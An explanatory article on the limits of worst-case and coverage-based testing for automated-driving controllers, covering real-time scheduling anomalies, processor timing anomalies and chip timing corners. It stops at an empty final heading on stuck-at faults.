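# Worst-case and coverage-based safety testing of learned and adaptive controllers

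## What a finite set of tests can show about a controller

A controller is the part of a system that turns measurements into actions. In an automated car, for example, it reads the sensors and operates the brakes, throttle and steering. Where a wrong action can injure people, engineers test the controller before anyone relies on it. In each test, they put it into one situation, record what it does and compare that with what it should have done. The controller will later operate in an enormous number of other situations, so a claim that it is safe always covers situations that were not tested.

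Engineers have two established methods for drawing broad conclusions from a few tests. In worst-case testing, they look for the most demanding situation, assuming that a system that can handle it can handle anything milder. In coverage-based testing, they divide the possible situations, or the parts of a program, into groups and make sure the tests include something from every group. Engineers developed both methods for computer hardware and conventional software, where designers write down the rules the system follows. It is much less clear that the methods work for controllers that engineers train on data, or that alter themselves while they run.

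The number of tests in a grid grows quickly with the number of quantities varied. For example, a traffic situation might be described by four quantities: the speed of a car, its distance from a junction, the distance of a second car approaching from the side, and the distance of a third car standing beyond the junction. Ten values for each give 10,000 combinations, which take a little more than a day to simulate at ten seconds per test. With six more quantities, such as the grip of the road or the density of the rain, the grid has 10 billion combinations, which would take over 3,000 years at the same pace. Even that grid has gaps, because one with speeds of 10 and 12 m/s but nothing between them leaves 11 m/s untested. A University of Washington lecture on software testing gives a simpler example, a function of three whole numbers between 1 and 10,000, which has a trillion possible inputs.

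The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. Goodenough and Gerhart, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), proved that properly structured tests can show the absence of errors if the rule for choosing them is reliable and valid. As Zhu, Hall and May explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), a rule is reliable if the program either passes every test set that satisfies the rule or fails every one, and valid if for every error some test set that satisfies the rule would reveal it. Researchers soon found that no computable rule meets both conditions, because for any finite list of tests one can write a program that gives the right answer on the list and the wrong answer everywhere else. What the tests show therefore depends on what else engineers know about the system.

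Three kinds of knowledge can justify extending a test result to untested cases. If the cases can be ranked by difficulty, a pass on a hard case covers the easier ones. If they can be sorted into classes of equivalent cases, one test can represent a whole class. If the tested cases were sampled at random, the results give a failure rate with an error bound, but they don't show whether the controller would pass any particular untested case.

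### Test cases, simulators and pass criteria

The complete controller of an automated vehicle is its driving system, which many test papers call an autopilot. The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as the initial state of the ego vehicle and the sequence of states its surroundings will go through. The driving system responds with its own sequence of states, and the two sequences together form a scenario. An oracle, a procedure that applies the pass criteria, checks the scenario for collisions, traffic violations or poor performance and returns pass or fail.

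Engineers can run such a test on a public road, on a closed course or in a simulator, a program that computes the motion of all the vehicles and supplies the driving system with artificial sensor data. They can't control when a lorry reaches a junction on a public road, but in a simulator they can set its arrival time to the most dangerous moment.

How much a pass shows depends on the test case and the pass criterion. Li and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a main road while another car approaches on it, both at the same constant speed. The cars can collide only if both are within a distance d of the merge point at once, which requires their distances from that point to differ by 2d or less. With d = 5 m, an ego vehicle that never reacts passes every test in which the difference exceeds 10 m. Li and colleagues call this false acceptance, and they want test cases in which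 the ego vehicle fails unless it changes its speed. The opposite error, false rejection, is failing a vehicle when its surroundings left it no safe way out. They cite a manual analysis of 192 simulated accidents produced by the test generator AV-Fuzzer, which found the other vehicles at fault in 151.

Driving systems also differ in design. A modular system, such as the open systems Apollo and Autoware, runs separate programs for perception, planning and control in sequence, and an engineer may be able to read its braking rule and check how it depends on speed. An end-to-end system, such as InterFuser or Transfuser, uses a trained neural network to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control commands, and the network contains no braking rule that an engineer could read. An adaptive controller, in a car or elsewhere, changes its own parameters while it runs, for instance by re-estimating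 the road's grip from wheel slip, so it may have different parameters an hour after the test.

### Passing the hardest case

Worst-case testing assumes monotone behaviour, meaning that a system that passes a test will also pass every less demanding test in a stated order. Sifakis (2026) states this assumption in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* as "if it can handle the worst, it can handle the best". Engineers have to justify both the order and the claim that the system's behaviour is monotone with respect to it.

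When a vehicle brakes for an obstacle, one test can cover many others. A vehicle that brakes at constant deceleration b from speed v stops after a distance v²/(2b). With b = 5 m/s², it needs 40 m from 20 m/s, 22.5 m from 15 m/s and 10 m from 10 m/s. The distance rises with speed, so a vehicle that stops from 20 m/s in the available space also stops from every lower speed. A fixed reaction delay t adds a distance vt, which also rises with speed, so the conclusion still holds. On a grid of ten speeds and ten obstacle distances, it is therefore enough to test each distance at the highest speed from which the vehicle should be able to stop, which takes at most ten tests instead of 100.

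Ten tests are needed instead of one because the cases are only partially ordered by difficulty, so there can be several hardest cases, and each needs its own test. For example, meeting an obstacle at 20 m/s with 45 m of room is neither harder nor easier than meeting it at 15 m/s with 25 m, because the first case has the higher speed and the second has the shorter distance.

The formula assumes that the brakes come on in the same way at every speed. Without that assumption, the physics proves only that the vehicle could stop from the lower speed, not that the controller would make it stop. For example, a controller might meet an obstacle 45 m ahead at 20 m/s, brake at once and stop with 5 m to spare. At 10 m/s, the same controller might not brake until the obstacle is 8 m away, perhaps because its designers wanted a smoother ride or because its training data held few examples of slow driving.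 The vehicle needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s, in a situation that is much easier, by any sensible ranking, than the one it passed.

Variation between runs can also make a vehicle fail an easier test than one it has passed. Suppose that the reaction delay can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds. In the test at 20 m/s the delay is 0.1 seconds, and the vehicle passes by stopping in 42 of the 45 m available. On a later run at 19 m/s the delay is 0.5 seconds. The vehicle travels 9.5 m before it brakes and would need another 36.1 m to stop, 45.6 m in all, so it fails. Sifakis reports that simulated tests have found AI driving systems without monotone behaviour, so neither fault is purely hypothetical.

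### Two kinds of worst case

Engineers speak of a worst case both for the system, which includes the delay in that example, and for its surroundings, which include the obstacle. Sifakis makes a related distinction between the World, which is everything outside an agent, and the Self, which is the agent's own hardware, software and stored knowledge. A tester can place the obstacle at the worst distance but usually cannot make the controller respond as slowly as it ever will, and a single run at that distance gives no evidence that the response was the slowest possible.

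Covering the worst case requires an upper bound on the controller's response delay. At 20 m/s, with 45 m of room and a braking distance of 40 m, the controller must respond within 5/20 = 0.25 seconds. A proof that the delay never exceeds 0.25 seconds shows that the vehicle will always stop in time at that speed and distance, but a single measurement of 0.1 seconds does not, because the delay could be longer on another occasion.

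A system's slowest response may not occur in the most dangerous scene. A perception program may take longest in dense traffic, where it has the most objects to process, but Li and colleagues point out that dense traffic can lower the risk because the vehicles move slowly. A tester who ranks scenes by vehicle speed alone would then skip the scene with the slowest response because it looks easy. Real-time computing specializes in bounding a system's response time, but even there, a task that finishes early can make others finish late.

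### One test for a whole class

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, state that every class in a partition must be homogeneous, meaning that either all its members pass or all of them fail. The partition does not need a ranking by difficulty. If a class mixes passing and failing members, the tester may pick one that passes while another fails in service.

Testers usually form the classes with a coverage criterion, a rule specifying which parts of a model, program or input space a set of tests must exercise. The simplest, statement coverage, requires the tests to execute every statement of a program at least once. Suppose a statement computes the time to a collision by dividing the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed. A test with a closing speed of 5 m/s executes the statement and passes, but a closing speed of zero causes a division by zero.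 Both inputs belong to the class of inputs that execute the statement, so the tests can reach 100% statement coverage and miss the fault.

Narrower classes help. Hamlet and Taylor describe the limiting case, in which all the inputs in a class should produce the same output and all of them do. One passing test from each such class would prove the program correct. To draw up the classes, however, engineers would need to know the program's output for every input, and with that knowledge they could prove correctness without running a test. The classes in real partitions mix inputs that pass with inputs that fail, to an unknown degree. Hamlet and Taylor recount an earlier comparison by Duran and Ntafos, in which partition testing did hardly better than random testing under assumptions that seemed to favour it. In Hamlet and Taylor's own models, partition testing is worthwhile when the classes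 are narrow and aim at failures that engineers have reason to expect.

For road vehicles, the classes are mostly sets of traffic situations. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) seeks the smallest set of scenarios that includes a minimum number of tests for each cell of an abstract grid and for each type of malfunction. Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) present *Paracosm*, a framework for programming simulated traffic, and measure coverage by the combinations of parameter values that the tests contain and by how evenly the test points fill the space. With ten parameters of ten values each, a few hundred tests can include every pair of values of every two parameters, while the full grid requires 10 billion tests. Relying on the smaller set assumes that no failure depends on three or more parameters at once.

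*SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage more ambitiously, as the degree to which a dataset includes all the conditions, behaviours and hazards that a system may meet where it is meant to operate, but concedes that nobody can expose a system to every such event. How fine the cells should be remains unsettled. In its review of earlier work, *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the complaint that equivalence classes and combinatorial selection give testers no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. The number of filled cells measures the breadth of testing, but it is evidence about untested cases only if the homogeneity assumption holds and the driving system behaves alike throughout each cell.

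### Sampling and the failure rate

Random sampling needs no theory of which cases resemble each other. The tester draws cases as they will occur in service and uses the results to bound the failure rate statistically. If the probability of a fatal accident is p for every mile, independent of other miles, the chance of n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, the tester needs this chance to be 5% or less, so n must be at least about 3/p.

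Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND (2016) used human drivers as their benchmark. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, about 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Showing that a driving system matches that rate takes 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the RAND work. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Li and colleagues put the requirement for driving systems at a stricter level, about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which by the same rule means 300 million hours without failure, or some 34,000 years for one vehicle. Butler and Finelli had already concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that confirming such low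 failure rates takes an impractically large amount of testing.

Sampling assumes that the cases are representative, which rules out counting tests that engineers chose because they looked likely to cause trouble. It also assumes that the controller and the traffic do not change. A December 2025 message in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls this "invariance of everything" and treats it as a best case, useful for exposing claims that would be too optimistic even if it held. A software update violates this assumption, and so does an adaptive controller, which is designed to change.

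An average can also hide where risk is concentrated. Another contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects to comparing automated driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones, and argues that hot-spots of risk matter as well as the net rate. A system could meet a target per million miles and still fail nearly every time at one rare kind of junction. Hamlet and Taylor have doubts about partitions but regard them as the only way to address catastrophic failures of this sort, which may be so rare that no one discovers them until the system is in use.

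## Worst-case reasoning in real-time computing and its known exceptions

In the braking example, the controller had to respond within 0.25 seconds every time. Real-time computing provides such guarantees for programs whose results are useless or dangerous if they come late. Researchers have proved that, on some kinds of computer, a system that meets its deadlines under the heaviest load also meets them under any lighter load. On other kinds, they have found counterexamples in which shorter tasks or extra processors make a system miss its deadlines.

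### Tasks, deadlines and worst-case execution time

A control computer often shares one processor among several programs, called tasks. One task might read the wheel sensors, another might compute the brake pressure, and a third might keep a log. Each task runs repeatedly, and each run is called a job. The time between the arrivals of successive jobs is the task's period, T. A job's response time is the time from its arrival to its completion, and its deadline is the longest response time that the engineers allow. Liu and Layland (1973), in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, give the example of a control computer that points an antenna at a spacecraft. They call an environment hard-real-time if the computer must meet every deadline, and soft-real-time if a statistical distribution of response times is good enough.

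To predict response times, engineers need to know how long each job will occupy the processor. A program's worst-case execution time, C, is the longest it can take to finish, over all inputs and all paths through its code. No algorithm can compute C for every program, partly because it may be impossible to predict how many times a loop will repeat. *Scalable and Precise Estimation and Debugging of the Worst-Case Execution Time* (2018) explains that automatic analysis can therefore give only an upper bound. Measured times, like the braking controller's measured delay, can be shorter than the worst case.

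Engineers calculate with an upper bound, C, on each job's execution time, although most jobs finish sooner. Baruah and Burns (2006), in *Sustainable Scheduling Analysis*, expect execution times to vary considerably in any realistic system, because a job may not take the longest path through its program and the bound may exceed even the time that path needs. A guarantee based on C is useful only if it still holds when jobs take less than C.

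### The critical instant

The scheduler is the program that decides which task runs next. A fixed-priority preemptive scheduler gives each task a permanent priority and interrupts a running job whenever a higher-priority job arrives. Liu and Layland studied this kind of scheduler on a single processor. They assumed that each task's jobs arrive at regular intervals, that tasks do not wait for each other, that each task's execution time is constant, and that each job must finish before the task's next job arrives.

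They proved that a job has its longest response time when it arrives at the same moment as jobs of all the higher-priority tasks, which they called the critical instant. Suppose a low-priority job arrives at time 0 and the jobs of a higher-priority task start arriving a little later. Moving the whole series of higher-priority jobs towards time 0 either leaves the low-priority job's completion time unchanged or causes more interruption before it is done. The delay is therefore greatest when the first higher-priority job also arrives at time 0, and the same argument applies to every other task of higher priority.

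Three tasks with execution times and periods (C, T) of (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 12), listed from highest to lowest priority, have 4 × 6 × 12 = 288 combinations of starting times, even if jobs arrive only at whole units of time. By this theorem, the engineer needs to check only the combination in which all three tasks start together.

In that case, the third task's response time R is its own execution time plus the time that the other two tasks use before it finishes. A task with period Tⱼ releases ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ jobs in R units of time, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The response time is therefore the smallest R that satisfies

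R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ,

where the sum covers all tasks of higher priority. Because R appears on both sides, engineers start with R = C and substitute repeatedly:

| R so far | Jobs of task 1 | Jobs of task 2 | New R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 |

The third task runs from time 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 9 to 10, finishing two units before its deadline. If its job had arrived at time 3, just after the other two tasks had completed their first jobs, it would still have finished at time 10, but its response time would have been 7.

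Liu and Layland also found the best way to assign fixed priorities, which is to give higher priority to tasks that run more often. Suppose that two tasks have periods of 2 and 5 and that the first takes 1 unit. The second can take up to 2 units without either task missing a deadline if the first has priority, but only 1 unit if the priorities are reversed.

Under this ranking, m tasks always meet their deadlines if together they use no more than a fraction m(2^(1/m) − 1) of the processor's time. The limit is about 0.78 for three tasks and approaches 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. It is quick to check, but some sets of tasks that exceed it still meet their deadlines. For example, the three tasks in the table use 1/4 + 2/6 + 3/12, or about 0.83, and the recurrence shows that they are safe.

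Liu and Layland thought regular arrivals and constant execution times were perhaps their least defensible assumptions. Where these vary, they suggested calculating with the shortest interval between jobs and the longest execution time. This applies worst-case testing to a calculation, and it relies on monotone behaviour, meaning that longer intervals and shorter jobs never make a task late.

### Sustainability

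Baruah and Burns prove that these tasks behave monotonically. In any interval that begins at a critical instant, the third task gets the processor time the other two don't use. If their jobs become shorter or less frequent, that time cannot shrink, so a job of the third task that would have finished by time R still does. For example, if the second task takes 1 unit instead of 2, the third task's response time falls from 10 to 6.

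They call this property sustainability and define it for schedulability tests, which calculate whether a system will meet all its deadlines. A test is sustainable if every system it accepts still meets its deadlines when jobs need less execution time, arrive later, have longer deadlines or have less release jitter, which is the delay between a job's arrival and when it may start. This must hold even if the parameters improve for only some jobs, or change back and forth while the system runs. Baruah and Burns distinguish sustainability from robustness, which means staying on time when conditions are worse than specified. A system can be fully sustainable, but no system is robust without limit, because enough extra work will overload any processor.

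Some schedulers are sustainable because they are optimal. An earliest-deadline-first scheduler always runs the job whose deadline is nearest. On a single processor with preemption and independent jobs, it meets every deadline whenever any scheduler could. If some jobs become shorter, the old schedule would still meet every deadline, with the processor idle during the time those jobs no longer need. The earliest-deadline-first scheduler therefore also meets every deadline, even if it runs the jobs in a different order.

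### When an early finish makes another task late

The proof for fixed priorities assumes that tasks do not wait for each other, but real tasks often share data. Baruah and Burns give an example in which one task finishes later because another finishes early. It has three tasks, X, Y and Z, in descending order of priority. Z uses a shared object, such as a block of memory, and Y cannot interrupt it while it does so. X arrives at time 0, Z at time 2 and Y at time 4. If X runs for its full 4 units, Y starts as soon as it arrives and finishes at time 8, before Z runs. If X finishes early, Z starts before Y arrives and is using the shared object from time 3. Y then has to wait for Z and finishes after time 8.

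Response-time analysis handles this problem by adding the longest possible wait for a shared object to the response time R, even if that wait never occurs. More exact methods calculate the actual wait when every job takes exactly its worst-case execution time C. These methods accept more systems, but a system they accept can miss a deadline if one job takes slightly less time than C.

Simulating the system with its specified parameters has the same weakness. In another example from Baruah and Burns, the first task takes 1 unit, has a period of 2 and may not start until 0.5 units after it arrives. The second task has lower priority, takes 1.5 units and has a deadline of 3. In a simulation, the second task runs from 0 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5, so it finishes in time. If a better timer removes the first task's delay, that task runs from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and the second task gets only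 1 of the 1.5 units it needs before its deadline. Response-time analysis would have rejected the original system because it gives the second task a worst-case response time of 3.5.

Running a task less often can also cause a missed deadline. Suppose that two tasks each need 1 unit of processor time every 2 units, and each job must finish within 1 unit of arriving. The first task starts at time 0 and the second at time 1, so they take turns. If the second task runs every 3 units instead, its second job arrives at time 4 together with a job of the first task, and one of the two must miss its deadline.

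Baruah and Burns also describe a real control system that got worse after a hardware upgrade, though they have no published reference for it. The old processor could not produce its output in the same cycle as the corresponding input, and the control engineers had chosen the control loop's time constant to suit that delay. A faster processor removed the delay, but nobody updated the time constant, so the quality of control fell. A check for missed deadlines cannot detect this fault, because the output came too early.

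### Graham's anomalies

On computers with several processors, monotone behaviour can fail even when tasks share no data and have no deadlines. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, analysed a simple scheduler that keeps its tasks in a fixed list. Whenever a processor becomes free, it takes the first task on the list that has not started and is not waiting for another task to finish. Each task runs to completion once started. If no task is ready, the processor stays idle until another processor finishes a task.

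Graham's 1969 example, which Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* builds up step by step, has nine tasks lasting 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 units. Task 9 must wait for task 1, and tasks 5 to 8 must wait for task 4. The priority list is in numerical order. On three processors, tasks 1, 2 and 3 start at time 0. When tasks 2 and 3 finish at time 2, one free processor takes task 4 and the other stays idle because nothing else is ready. Task 1 finishes at time 3, while tasks 5 to 8 are still waiting for task 4, so task 9 starts and runs until time 12. Task 4 finishes at time 4, and the other two processors then run tasks 5 to 8 in pairs, also finishing at time 12.

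Now suppose every task is one unit shorter. Tasks 1 and 4 both finish at time 2, so tasks 5 to 9 become ready together. The scheduler follows the list and starts tasks 5, 6 and 7. Task 9, which now lasts 8 units, waits until time 5 and finishes at time 13. There are nine fewer units of work, but the last task finishes one unit later. If the scheduler had started task 9 at time 2, all the tasks would have finished by time 10.

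Adding a fourth processor, or removing the rule that tasks 5 to 8 must wait for task 4, also delays the finish:

| Change to the original system | Task 9 starts | Last task finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12 |
| Every task one unit shorter | 5 | 13 |
| A fourth processor | 6 | 15 |
| Tasks 5 to 8 need not wait for task 4 | 7 | 16 |

In the original system, task 9, the longest, starts early only because tasks 5 to 8 are not yet ready. Each of the changes lets those tasks start first, so task 9 runs mostly alone at the end. Harvey Mudd College attributes the anomalies to the priority rule, which is easy to apply but misses improvements that require departing from the list order. The delay comes from a changed decision. Similarly, a driving system might switch from giving way to going first after a small change in the traffic.

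Graham proved a limit on how much longer the tasks can take. If a set of tasks takes time w on n processors, and the same tasks then run on n′ processors with the same or shorter execution times, the same or fewer waiting rules and the list in any order, the new time is at most (1 + (n − 1)/n′)w.

Graham proves this by bounding the idle time in the new schedule. A processor can be idle only when every unstarted task is waiting for another one. He shows that there is a chain of tasks, each waiting for the one before, such that some processor is working on the chain whenever any other is idle. The original schedule also had to run this chain in sequence, so the chain takes at most w. At most n′ − 1 processors are idle at a time, so the total idle time is at most (n′ − 1)w. The total work is at most nw, because the original schedule completed it on n processors in time w. Adding these two bounds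 and dividing by n′ gives the limit.

For three processors before and after the change, the limit is 5/3. If the nine tasks take 12 units when each runs for its worst-case time, an engineer can therefore promise that they will finish within 20 units, whatever their actual execution times. This is much weaker than the 12 units that monotone behaviour would allow. Graham also showed that no smaller limit holds in general, by constructing examples that come arbitrarily close to it. He had little evidence on how typical such cases are, but reported computer simulations in which ratios of 1.1 or more were quite common.

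Allowing the scheduler to interrupt jobs can restore monotone behaviour. Vardanega's *Real-time systems* cites a 1994 result by Ha and Liu that reducing execution times never delays a completion if the jobs do not wait for each other. The result applies to several processors that share all jobs, are never idle while a job could run, and interrupt jobs according to fixed priorities. It does not hold for schedulers that cannot interrupt jobs.

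Ha and Liu's result does not apply to Graham's example, where some tasks wait for others, but letting the scheduler interrupt tasks still removes the anomaly. The scheduler would interrupt task 9 at time 4 to run tasks 5, 6 and 7, and the last task would finish at time 16, compared with 12 without interruptions. If every task were one unit shorter, the last task would finish at time 13.

### Timing anomalies inside a processor

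A single processor can show similar anomalies, because many processors execute a program's instructions out of order. Such a processor has several units, for instance one for integer arithmetic and one for multiplication, and starts an instruction as soon as its inputs and a suitable unit are available. It also has a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If the data an instruction needs are in the cache, the access is a hit and takes little time. Otherwise it is a miss, and the processor has to fetch the data from the slower main memory.

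Engineers who calculated worst-case execution times used to assume that a cache miss was always worse than a hit. Lundqvist and Stenström (1999), in *Timing Anomalies in Dynamically Scheduled Microprocessors*, showed that a hit can make the whole program slower, and introduced the term "timing anomaly" for this. The table below shows a simplified version of their example, with illustrative durations in processor cycles. Instruction B needs the result of A, and D needs the result of C. B and C compete for the integer unit, and C is ready from cycle 1.

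| Instruction | If A is a hit | If A is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| A, loads a value from memory | 0–1 | 0–6 |
| B, uses the integer unit | 1–3 | 6–8 |
| C, uses the integer unit | 3–5 | 1–3 |
| D, a long multiplication | 5–11 | 3–9 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

After a hit, B is ready at cycle 1. It comes before C in the program, so it gets the integer unit first, and C and the long multiplication have to wait. After a miss, B is not ready at cycle 1, so C goes first and the multiplication starts two cycles earlier. The whole sequence therefore finishes two cycles sooner, even though the miss makes A five cycles slower.

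*A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies* (Reineke, Wachter and colleagues, 2006) defines timing anomalies formally by comparing all the runs that a processor model allows for the same sequence of instructions. The model has a timing anomaly if some run that departs from the slowest option at least once takes longer than every run that always takes it. The processor is deterministic, but the analysis has to consider several runs because its model simplifies the hardware and some of the input data is unknown. Whether an anomaly appears can therefore depend on how precise the model is.

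They distinguish three types of anomaly. Scheduling anomalies have the same cause as Graham's, but his limit does not apply to them because it assumes identical processors, and the units inside a processor differ. Speculation anomalies arise when a processor predicts which way a program will branch and fetches instructions in advance. If the prediction is wrong, a cache hit leaves time to fetch more useless instructions, which push useful data out of the cache, while a miss takes so long that the processor detects the error before fetching them. Cache anomalies arise because, under some rules for choosing which data to discard, a miss leaves the cache in a better state for the code that follows.

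Simple processors can have timing anomalies too. Lundqvist and Jakob Engblom had claimed that processors whose units all work strictly in program order were free of them, but Lundqvist corrected this in his doctoral thesis. Reineke and colleagues report that the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which has a simple in-order design, shows anomalies because of its cache rule. *Timing Anomalies Reloaded* (2010) demonstrates another on the LEON2, also a fairly simple processor. Because of such anomalies, an engineer who empties the cache before timing a program, expecting the slowest possible run, may record a time shorter than the worst case.

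### Remedies and their costs

Engineers can keep the hardware and analyse every possible path. As *Timed Games for Computing Worst-Case Execution-Times* (2010) explains, execution time is "in some sense monotonic" on a processor without anomalies, so the analysis can follow only the slower outcome at each uncertain step. With anomalies, it may have to follow both. Twenty memory accesses that could each be a cache hit or miss produce 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. Lundqvist and Stenström found this analysis impractical with the techniques then known, and proposed code changes that make anomalies impossible.

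Later researchers have looked for more compact ways to store the combinations. For processors that execute instructions out of order, *Computing Execution Times with eXecution Decision Diagrams* (2022) uses decision diagrams, which merge combinations that lead to the same result. The reduction in storage depends on how many combinations can be merged.

Baruah and Burns recommend sustainable scheduling tests even where more exact ones exist. A sustainable test may reject systems that would have met every deadline, so engineers may have to buy a faster processor or run fewer tasks. Requiring sustainability also rules out some useful techniques. According to Baruah and Burns, the only safe way to analyse staggered starting times seems to be to ignore them, so a system that needs the staggering to meet its deadlines would be rejected.

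Predictable hardware avoids the problem. *Scalable and Precise Estimation and Debugging of the Worst-Case Execution Time* argues that "analysis-friendly" processors would give more precise time bounds with less computation, and would let programmers find timing faults the way they now find functional ones. The main obstacle is speed, because the caches, prediction and reordering that make timing hard to predict also make the average program faster. Researchers have designed predictable cores that aim to keep some of these features. SIC (2018) is a pipelined core with a proof of timing predictability, and MINOTAuR still executes instructions speculatively. Others have used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the timing of certain processor pipelines is monotone (2024).

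Researchers are still discussing how to define a timing anomaly. Papers from 2012, 2021 and 2022 discuss what counts as one, test the existing definitions and examine the role of causality in them. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) builds on this work and proposes an anomaly-free scheduler for computers that combine different kinds of processor. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) deals with chains of tasks in which each task uses the previous one's output. In a car, such a chain might run from the camera through perception and planning to the brakes. Whether the car stops in time depends on the total delay across the chain, so engineers need to show that finishing one step early cannot increase that total.

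## Extreme conditions and coverage criteria in chips and safety-critical software

Measuring execution time in processor cycles assumes that the chip finishes each step within one cycle. This depends on how fast its transistors switch, which varies from chip to chip and with supply voltage and temperature. Chip makers therefore check timing at the extremes of chip-to-chip variation, voltage and temperature. Chip makers and developers of safety-critical software use coverage criteria to catch wrong results as well as late ones.

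### Timing at the corners

A digital chip keeps intermediate results in flip-flops, small memory cells that take in a new value at every tick of a clock. The signal passes through logic gates between one flip-flop and the next. *Analysis of boundary point (break point) in Linear Delay Model* (2014) explains that the receiving flip-flop's setup time limits the longest delay on this path, and its hold time limits the shortest. The new value must arrive a little before the next tick for the flip-flop to store it, but not so soon after the current tick that it disturbs the value the flip-flop is still storing.

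A corner is a combination of extreme values of process, voltage and temperature (PVT), where "process" means variation in manufacturing. Most chips contain two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, and a production run can make either kind faster or slower than intended. *A Digital Delay Model Supporting Large Adversarial Delay Variations* (2023) describes process corners as combinations of fast or slow n-type and p-type transistors. Engineers abbreviate these to two letters, such as SS if both kinds are slow and FF if both are fast.

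*ACTreS* (2021), which presents a method for designing clock circuits, reports that the gates of one standard library were 1.6 times as fast at the fast corner as under typical conditions, and 2.5 times as fast as at the slow corner. By these ratios, a path that typically takes 640 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) takes 400 on the fastest chips and 1,000 on the slowest. With a setup time of 50 picoseconds, the typical chip needs a clock period of 690 picoseconds and the slowest needs 1,050.

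Fast chips can fail too. Suppose a very short path typically takes 40 picoseconds and the hold time is 30 picoseconds. On the fastest chips, the new value arrives after 25 picoseconds and corrupts the old one. A slower clock would not help, because the same tick releases the new value and triggers the next flip-flop to store the old one.

Two corners can represent the whole permitted range of transistor speed, voltage and temperature if delay changes in only one direction with each quantity. If slower transistors, lower voltage and higher temperature never shorten the delay, then the delay is longest with the slowest transistors that the maker accepts, the minimum voltage and the maximum temperature. A design that meets its setup times at this corner meets them everywhere in the range. The opposite corner gives the shortest delay and is used to check hold times.

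The simulations in *A Digital Delay Model Supporting Large Adversarial Delay Variations* partly check these directions. In a circuit of inverters, the simplest logic gates, 10% more supply voltage shortened the delay, and heating it to 85 °C lengthened the delay only slightly. The simulations also included transistors after 20 years of use, because wear changes the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Checking new transistors at the three PVT extremes therefore does not cover an aged chip.

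Engineers also rely on regular behaviour within each corner. For every type of gate at each corner, they tabulate the delay at selected input rise times and output loads, and each entry requires a detailed circuit simulation. *Analysis of boundary point (break point) in Linear Delay Model* explains that fewer simulations are needed where the delay rises linearly, and derives a formula for where that linear range ends at different voltages and temperatures.

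### Temperature inversion

Heat has two opposite effects on a transistor. It makes the charge carriers less mobile, which reduces the current and slows the circuit. It also lowers the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on, which increases the current. At a high supply voltage the loss of mobility usually matters more, so the circuit is slowest when hot. At a low supply voltage the change in threshold can matter more, making the circuit slowest when cold. Engineers call this reversal temperature inversion.

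A textbook approximation makes the current proportional to μ(V − Vₜ)², where μ is the mobility, V the supply voltage and Vₜ the threshold. At a given supply voltage, a gate's delay is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the current. Suppose that heating a chip from −40 to 125 °C halves the mobility and lowers the threshold from 0.45 to 0.30 V. With the cold mobility set to 1, the formula gives these relative currents:

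| Supply voltage | Current at −40 °C | Current at 125 °C | Slower when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 V | 0.75² = 0.56 | 0.5 × 0.90² = 0.41 | hot |
| 0.6 V | 0.15² = 0.023 | 0.5 × 0.30² = 0.045 | cold |

The 0.6 V circuit's delay is twice as long at −40 °C as at 125 °C, so a designer who assumes that heat is the worst case and checks only at 125 °C would miss the longer delay.

Near 0.81 V, the delays at the two temperature extremes are almost equal. If the threshold falls steadily with temperature and the mobility follows a power of absolute temperature, the delay in this example peaks between the corners, at about 26 °C, where it is 1% to 2% longer than at either extreme.

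Designers responded to temperature inversion by adding corners, and now check setup times with slow transistors and low voltage at both the highest and lowest temperatures. As long as delay has no peak between the extremes of any quantity, the slowest of the 2³ = 8 combinations of extremes is still the slowest overall, although designers can't tell in advance which one it will be. If delay does peak in between, they need a safety margin or extra checks at intermediate temperatures. *A High-Speed Differential Hybrid Voltage Level Shifter With Simultaneous Multi-Level Outputs* (2026) includes intermediate temperatures for a circuit that converts signals between voltage levels, plotting its timing jitter (small random shifts in when the signal changes) at five process corners from −40 to 90 °C.

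Timing tools now check many corners in one run, together with the chip's operating modes and the extremes of resistance and capacitance in its wiring. A corner treats all n-type transistors on the chip as equally fast or slow, and likewise all p-type ones, but transistors of the same type can vary in speed within a chip. A hold-time failure can occur when the gates carrying the data are fast and those carrying the clock to the receiving flip-flop are slow. Timing tools therefore also allow for variation within a chip, using margins added to the calculated delays or statistical models.

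### Stuck-at faults and functional coverage

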